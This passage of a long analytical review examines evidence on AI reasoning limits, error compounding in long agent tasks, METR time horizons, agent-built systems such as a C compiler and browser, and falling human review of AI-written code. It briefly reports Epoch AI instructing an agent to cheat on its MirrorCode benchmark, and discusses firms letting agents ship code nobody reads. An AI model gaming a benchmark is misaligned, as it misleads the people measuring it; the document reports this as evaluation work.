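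*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, attributed some of the failures to the model and some to the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. But when River Crossing was limited to solvable versions, it reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes around 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

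### How later models do

Without tools, newer models still lose accuracy abruptly as puzzles get harder. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than half. The researchers argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, so a sudden drop suggests pattern matching.

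That inference is doubtful, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with 12, even though its accuracy per move is the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. The same collapse appeared, and it was consistent with small random errors building up.

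A different harness can remove the collapse without any change to the network. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a solution for 20 disks, just over a million moves, using a system that gave the model one small step at a time and chose among its answers by vote. A system built from transformers could not have done this if the transformer itself set a ceiling at eight disks. The sceptic can fairly reply that people decided how to divide the task into steps.

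Voting works less well when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for the checkers puzzle and asked for each move separately. On a board with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was nearly always right but got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so the wrong answer usually won the vote. Having the model plan several moves ahead corrected many of these errors. Different models failed on largely different moves, which suggests that the weak points come more from each model's training than from the shared design. The errors also support the sceptic's third premise, since nobody could have predicted them from how hard the moves look to a person.

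### The test from mathematics

Puzzles measure careful execution, which Lunt counts as shallow thinking. Original mathematics is a better test of deep thinking, and until recently the evidence was mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's paper. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute then found models solving visual puzzles through superficial shortcuts. Lunt argued that recall and shallow thinking may be enough for olympiad problems, because some school students can solve them in a few hours and models have trained on millions of similar ones.

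That answer does not work for problems that nobody had solved. Four results from the autumn of 2026 matter most here.

3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that they satisfy all of a list of short conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On October 26, OpenAI released a refutation by an AI, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm ten days earlier, with no human input.

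In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that closely resembles the determinant, which is easy to compute. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, also came out that month. Mathematicians had found it with the help of AI.

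In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, Live Science reported. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This result is weaker evidence of originality than the others, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

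The 3-SAT result is the strongest evidence against a ceiling, because there was no answer for a model to memorise, and much of the literature it could have trained on assumed that the hypothesis was true. Lunt had given scientific breakthroughs as an example of what deep thinking produces, and predicted that AI would still not make important ones at the end of 2027 except by accident. Finding a fast algorithm where experts expected none is a scientific breakthrough. Unless the companies' internal models no longer use the transformer, its fixed depth does not stop a model from making new and useful connections.

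A sceptic can still point out that proofs are unusually easy to check. Lean, the program used for several of these results, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts therefore needs only a few thousand, because Lean can pick out the correct ones. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find about five correct proofs among 5,000 that may all look convincing. OpenAI's agents spent the equivalent of 100 years of continuous work on Navier–Stokes, so we can infer little from the result about how often any one agent was right.

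However, checking does not explain how the models came up with the ideas. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to write 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000, so a search that relied on the checker alone would never find a correct answer. The models had to propose approaches good enough that a few thousand or a few million attempts would include a correct one.

The results don't show how well models reason when they get no signal that they are wrong. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, even GPT-6 Astra wrote no paper that met all the specialists' conditions, although the problems there were less famous than these. The comparison is loose, because some of the proofs came from stronger internal models and far larger budgets. But if the number of layers were the main obstacle, it should have limited models in mathematics too, where a single argument can take hundreds of dependent steps.

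## Why do agents fail on long tasks, and do better models fix it?

Even if the number of layers doesn't stop a model from reasoning, a long task gives it more chances to go wrong. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued from this that language models are doomed. A model bases each token on the ones before it, so one bad token can take the rest of the answer off course.

The simplest form of the argument assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that nobody ever repairs an error. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps a model completes half the time:

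n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore has almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps. But by the same formula, a gain of less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.99%, makes the tasks it can manage a hundred times as long.

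*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is half the first. But the length of task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success doubles both times, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. The doubling continues only while the error rate keeps halving. If the error rate levels off above zero, the length stops growing.

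### Mistakes in following a known plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes even when they are told exactly what to do. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The main test used open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without a chain of thought.

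All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer. The benefit of extra size did not appear to shrink, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

Sinha and colleagues think the same weakness explains Apple's puzzle results. A model that follows the right method for dozens of moves and then makes a mistake has failed to carry out a plan, which is different from being unable to reason. Both failures produce a wrong program, but they have different remedies. When the model knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out, ordinary software can often take over the routine steps.

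The constant-accuracy formula overestimated these models because their accuracy fell as the turns went by. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong. To find out why accuracy fell, they edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made.

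The researchers call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models are trained to predict text, and a string of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so the length of the text alone no longer reduced their accuracy much. They still got worse when the researchers added errors. The effect also appeared in more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

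Earlier mistakes had little effect on reasoning models. With chain of thought switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history full of wrong answers as after a perfect one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also removed their earlier chains of thought, which may have helped them work on each turn independently. Removing old turns helped ordinary models too, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

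In a final test, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could total no more than about six words. With a chain of thought, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step and Sonnet's about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the list five times as long. The comparison is loose because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas the steps of a real project often depend on one another.

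Models released since the study have kept doing better on METR's tasks, which also require planning. In version 1.1 of METR's test, the 50% time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to METR's data, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. It suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

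Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, since three stretches of work at 80% success each give about 51% overall. We can test this against METR's data.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
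| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 16 hours or more | about 4 hours | 0.25 or less |

Ord considered the first ratio close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. The later ratios fit worse. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's report on GPT-5, as summarised in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Naam read the four-hour figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart. The first four rows use METR's original tasks, and the last two use version 1.1, for which METR (2026) raised the 50% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

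The 12-hour figure is especially uncertain. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take it literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But 70 minutes would be only 22% of the true horizon even if that horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval.

A low ratio means a flatter curve, on which success falls slowly as tasks get longer. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. GPT-5 succeeded in every try on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If each of those tasks were a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six tries on only about one in 64.

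A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to flatten the curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is then about two hours and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, even though the failure rate is constant within each kind of task. Someone using such an agent would find it more useful to know whether a task is easy or hard for the agent than to know how long it is.

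### Better models keep the same curve

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change with length. It can be written as:

P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord gave up the constant rate because of this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

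Newer models had much lower failure rates overall, but k showed no clear improvement. Better models therefore shift the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. An agent with the same 50% horizon as a person would do worse than the person on very long tasks and better on very short ones. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a value of k closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was so much longer than its 80% horizon. He was puzzled when the estimate was close to those for other agents.

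Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. METR's data cannot confirm this, because they record whether an attempt succeeded and not when it went wrong. The mixture of easy and hard tasks described above would also give a k below 1, even if no agent became less likely to fail as it worked. People succeeded on about half of tasks at 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord points out that a mixture, in this case of people with different abilities, could produce this pattern too.

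The falling failure rate also appears outside METR's tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length should have reduced success to about 21%, but the agents succeeded on 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers choose what to delegate, though, so the longer tasks may be of a different kind.

### Is 50% success worth anything?

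When METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, many people took it to mean that AI would soon work alone for days. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that a graph of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Mythos had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% standard, and would have had far more room to improve at 80% or 95%. His objection is sound but limited, because an agent that succeeds half the time can still save a programmer a lot of work if someone can tell the good results from the bad. It is of little use if its work goes straight to customers.

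People usually reply that reliability is rising too. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Even Witkin, who thinks the METR graph is almost worthless as evidence about jobs, agrees that the two horizons have improved at similar rates. Both grew about 16-fold from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview.

The 80% horizon grew unevenly between those two models. It grew by only a third from o3 to Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon tripled, and then grew about ninefold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. It appears to have caught up some with the 50% horizon, but this may be partly an artifact, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure a 50% horizon above 16 hours. By the rough estimate given earlier, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks barely grew between March and October 2026. The reply to Marcus is therefore stronger for benchmarks than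 for real work.

If the horizons do rise together, models will still reach higher reliability on tasks of a given length, but later. Under the constant-rate model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it needs roughly six doublings to reach the current 50% horizon. That would take about four years at the original pace of seven months per doubling, or 22 months at the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November.

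The size of this gap depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate model anchored at 12 hours gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. A curve drawn through both the 12-hour and 70-minute figures gives 19 seconds if it is METR's type and 7 seconds if it is Hamilton's. These two types fit METR's data about equally well because they differ mainly at success rates that nobody has measured. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

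METR expects them to follow a similar trend to the others but does not publish them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR's version 1.1 has 228.

### What repair changes

Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less to larger models. These tools undermine LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent, because a coding agent can try again when a test fails, or save a working version before each change and restore it if the change goes wrong.

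Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, and a check after each step catches 90% of those mistakes. When the check catches one, the harness restores the last saved state and the agent retries. Only about 0.1% of steps then end in an undetected mistake, so the task length that the agent has a 50% chance of completing rises from 69 steps to nearly 700. This requires no change to the model, and the agent repeats only about 1% of its steps.

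This calculation assumes that failing once doesn't make a second attempt less likely to succeed. In the checkers puzzle described earlier, GPT-5.2 got certain moves wrong more than half the time, so repeating the request often repeated the error. A different model or a different way of dividing the task may help more than another try. Self-conditioning is another reason to restore an earlier state, at least for models without a chain of thought. If the harness restores the files but not the conversation, the model still has its old mistakes in its context.

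METR's time horizons already reflect some error correction, because its agents can run their code and fix it. But few of the tasks can be ruined by a single mistake. The same agents would have shorter horizons on work where they could make permanent mistakes, such as deleting a company's only copy of its customer records.

### What a system of 100,000 lines requires

Suppose agents build a system of 100,000 lines through 2,000 changes of 50 lines, each of which would take a person a day. If 80% of the changes are right, about 400 are faulty. To have an even chance of getting every change right, the agents need a success rate of 99.965% per change, or about one failure in 2,900. A tester would have to see about 8,600 changes in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agents fail so rarely. METR's version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

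Requiring every change to be right is too strict, since useful software always contains faults. But even an owner willing to accept 20 faulty changes in 2,000 needs a 99% success rate on day-long tasks. The best model METR had measured by May had an 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours.

Checks can help agents reach that figure. If agents get 80% of changes right and retry whenever a check finds a fault, the check must catch about 96% of faulty changes to leave only 20 in the finished system. If they get 98% right, the check needs to catch only half of the faulty ones. Improving either the model or the check can therefore make up for weaknesses in the other, as long as the two don't miss the same faults. When one model writes both the code and its tests, the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and the check will then catch fewer faults than you would expect from its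 results on other code. Changes that are correct on their own can conflict, so a large system also needs checks on how its parts work together.

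## What happens when agents build large systems and nobody reads the code?

By early 2026, agents had built several systems of 100,000 lines or more without anyone having to approve each change. Three companies published enough detail for outsiders to judge the results. Agents at Anthropic built a C compiler, agents at OpenAI built a product for the company's own staff, and agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a web browser.

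### A compiler in two weeks

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished program. A line of code takes perhaps ten tokens, so most of the output was reasoning, commands and code they later replaced.

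Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so no other agent would start it. It then made its change, merged it with the others' work and stopped. The harness replaced it with a new agent, which had to learn the state of the project from notes earlier agents had left.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. Near the end, agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic tests to prevent this. In a suite of hundreds of tests, each agent could work on a different failure. But building Linux, the operating system that the compiler was meant to build, is one task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes.

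The solution was to check the new compiler against GCC, a long-established C compiler. The harness compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If Linux then ran, those files had not triggered the fault. If it failed, the harness could narrow the search by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let each agent look for a different bug.

The finished compiler builds a working Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that step exceeds 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. It can't compile some other projects. Even at its best settings, it produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking what already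 worked.

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the widely used LLVM compiler tools, later reviewed the code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write. The compiler therefore shows that agents can build a working system of this size without line-by-line review. It is not as reliable as reviewed human code, which was the standard suggested at the start, although GCC is a demanding comparison because it has had decades of work.

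Carlini had given the same task to earlier models, so the project also offers some evidence about progress between models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Three months later, Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. The gains on this task do not seem to be shrinking, though a small improvement can seem large when it is just enough to make something work.

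### A browser and other copies

Cursor's browser was about ten times as large. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes how Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once. Some planned the work and divided it into tasks, which others carried out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was finished. Willison reports that Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, calls it FastRender.

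Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser in about a week, according to d3dev's summary of Cursor's account. They used trillions of tokens, while building the compiler took about two billion. If Cursor's token count covers only the browser, the browser took at least several hundred times as many tokens as the compiler for ten times as much code. d3dev adds that results improved when Cursor removed an agent whose job was to integrate the others' work, so more supervision by agents did not always help.

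In notes reposted as Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison describes trying the browser on Google's homepage. The page looked mostly right, but the name on the tab was garbled, the buttons had lost their styling and a huge plus icon appeared beside one of them. Anyone can see such faults, but a browser also has to stop malicious websites from taking over the computer, and a page that looks right is no evidence that the browser can do this.

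Cursor's agents were also working on a copy of Excel, at 1.6 million lines, and an emulator of Windows 7, at 1.2 million. In two other projects, agents changed Cursor's existing software. They rewrote its video rendering to run 25 times faster, and they spent more than three weeks moving its code from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The sizes of the unfinished copies show how much code agents can write, but are weak evidence of its quality. The rendering work is better evidence because Cursor put it into production.

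### Dark factories and OpenAI's product

Some firms have a rule that nobody reads the code. People call these firms dark factories, after factories where robots work with the lights off. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Online reactions to such rules were mixed. Some critics faulted the code that dark factories had published, while others wanted people to keep the final decision on each change or to review only certain matters.

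OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of working this way. It describes a product for which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the code, tests and documentation. Three engineers began the work in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. Five months after the start, the product had about a million lines of code, hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes the product as a desktop data-analysis agent.

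ZenML describes a ban on human code review, but Lopopolo writes that people could review changes if they wanted to and that agents did almost all the reviewing. The volume of code explains why. The team merged about 1,500 changes, and the product grew by roughly 670 lines per change. Each engineer merged an average of 3.5 changes a day, or about 2,300 lines, which would have taken nearly eight hours to read at 300 lines an hour.

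The engineers' job was to break goals into smaller pieces, turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria and check the results. They also gave Codex ways to run the application, operate its interface and read its logs, so it could reproduce faults and confirm repairs. When Codex got stuck, they looked for a missing tool or document and had Codex write it. Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked these tools and documents.

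Code quality still declined, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the project, including bad ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up with the agents. They then wrote their preferences down as rules that a program could check, such as which parts of the system may depend on which others. Agents now regularly look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

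Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. The project counts against the strictest form of the review claim, since people used a system of a million lines that nobody had to read. But Lopopolo gives no failure rate to compare with that of software that people wrote and reviewed, writing only that the product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed". Most of the users were OpenAI employees, who could report faults to the team that built it. A commentary on the project, *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not remove people altogether.

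### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Companies choose which of their projects to describe, so a benchmark with fixed rules is a useful check. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing its code. The model can run the original with any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access.

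To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the model, so it cannot pass by storing a list of expected answers. Epoch AI also told an agent to try to get a high score by cheating, and the agent failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure. In the longest run, a model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

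When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder in that it leaves out the smallest programs and has models write each of the other 15 in two languages, usually including the less common Ada. Its limits are more generous, at ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the 56%, and no model has solved all of it.

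The models had probably seen the original programs' code in training. However, they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but does not explain most of the results.

### A right answer to check against

The correct behavior of the compiler, the browser, the copies of Excel and Windows, and the MirrorCode programs was defined before the agents began. Carlini could compare the new compiler with GCC. Browser makers have published standards and large sets of tests for whether a browser follows them, which Willison calls "the cheat code" for such a project. MirrorCode supplies the original program.

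The owner of a new system usually has none of this. An insurer that wants a program for a new kind of policy has to decide what should happen when a customer moves abroad halfway through the year, and can't get the answer from an existing program. If the agents guess wrong and write their tests from the same guess, the tests will pass. These projects show that agents can carry out a very precise specification at a large scale, but they provide less evidence about whether agents can work from a vague one.

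This limit is serious, but agents can still do a great deal of work despite it. When a bank moves an old COBOL system to Java, engineers can run both systems on the same transactions and compare the results. According to Willison's summary, Lattner also thinks that rewriting and translating software are becoming jobs for AI, while design matters more than before.

OpenAI's product is the exception because it had no earlier version to copy. People specified what it should do gradually, through acceptance criteria and users' complaints. This makes the project more like ordinary software development than the compiler was, but the result is harder to judge because no outside standard defines what the product should do.

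### How much merged code goes unread?

Outside these experiments, people are reading a smaller share of the code that goes into working systems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of changes each engineer merged. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Over roughly that time, the company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of new changes.

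| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company was also making about 3.1 times as many changes, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People commented on more changes than before, but not enough to keep up with the increase. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully or without reading it at all, so people probably read less than 68% of the code.

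The pattern is similar in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes in each quarter studied. Someone other than the contributor had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so it may reflect who uses AI most.

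People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that merged at least 300 in a quarter, down from about half in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI. The drop was smaller among projects that were active throughout the period.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI and to 46% for the rest. Regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code as before, which suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments in total, spread over more code.

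Some staff at the leading AI companies say they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, describes a company where people mostly step in when something goes wrong. These companies run and depend on very large systems every day, so the practice has gone well beyond demonstrations. We can't tell from these statements how often the unread code fails.

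### What happened to quality?

The best evidence on this question comes from the company that doubled its output. As AI use grew there, a slightly smaller share of changes were reverts, which undo an earlier change, often because it caused trouble. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If unread code had been causing frequent, obvious failures, He and colleagues should have seen reverts rise.

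Reverts reveal only some problems, though, because a team may fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the first, or not notice it for a year. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that a typical developer's reverts increased 1.4-fold while all their changes increased 1.8-fold. The company may also have let AI handle its safer changes. Most importantly, the study compares different periods, and AI-written changes with others, but it does not compare changes that someone reviewed with similar changes that nobody reviewed, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about review. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower damage.

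Experienced reviewers find faults that tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines repairs in SWE-bench Verified, the successor to the benchmark described at the start. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the rejection rate ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

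METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions and used human-written changes as a baseline. The finding supports the sceptic's fourth premise, that no other check is as good as a person reading the code, at least for the tests in this benchmark. But a maintainer can reject a working change for being clumsy or ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many changes were faulty. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to criticism. METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities.

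The agents METR tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The nearest equivalent for newer models is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. It builds on a method in which open-source maintainers write the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. On an earlier version with smaller tasks and less demanding criteria, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

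Cognition calculates these scores by adding up weighted criteria and giving zero to any solution that fails an essential one, so they don't measure the share of changes fit to merge. The best models of autumn 2026 were still a long way from full marks. In Cognition's experience, models struggle to work out what a user wants, respect unstated limits and foresee the long-term effects of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has some reason to play down such weaknesses.

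### Security across two generations

Security faults are especially dangerous in unread code because a program with a serious one can work perfectly until someone attacks it. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, the security company Endor Labs measured how often agents wrote working code and how often they wrote secure code. The last column assumes that all the secure code also worked.

| Agent and model | Working | Secure | Working but insecure |
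|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, security improved by 14 percentage points, almost as much as function did. The insecure share of working programs fell from about 70% to 58%, but the share of all tasks that ended in working, insecure code did not fall. A company that shipped every program that passed its functional tests would have shipped a larger number of secure programs with the newer model, but about as many insecure ones.

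These figures are strong evidence against relying on functional tests alone, but weaker evidence for line-by-line review, because readers can also miss security faults and other programs can look for them. Endor Labs sells security tools, and a test designed to reveal vulnerabilities probably contains more opportunities for them than ordinary work does. The case for review would need evidence that human code is more secure on the same tasks after a colleague has read it.

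### More code and more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% rise, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. If unread code were as useful as reviewed code, a large rise in coding should bring a large rise in finished software.

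Much of the extra code may be worthless or still awaiting review. Each release may also contain more, or deciding what to build and getting people to use it may always have been the slower parts, as Brooks would have predicted. The study did not separate reviewed code from unreviewed code, so it does not show which of these explanations is right. It does show that lines written and changes merged are poor measures of what agents have achieved, including in the projects described above.

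After ten months, the company studied by He and colleagues reached its target of doubling merged changes per engineer. The changes also became larger, so engineers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied merged changes per engineer by about 1.5. They also could not measure how much the added code was worth to the company or its customers.

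### Maintenance over years

Large systems often stay in use for decades, but most of the projects here were months old at most when their makers described them. Lopopolo writes that OpenAI doesn't know how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years. The early signs are mixed. Carlini's agents kept breaking old features once the compiler grew large, and OpenAI's code needed constant cleanup, though its engineers automated most of it.

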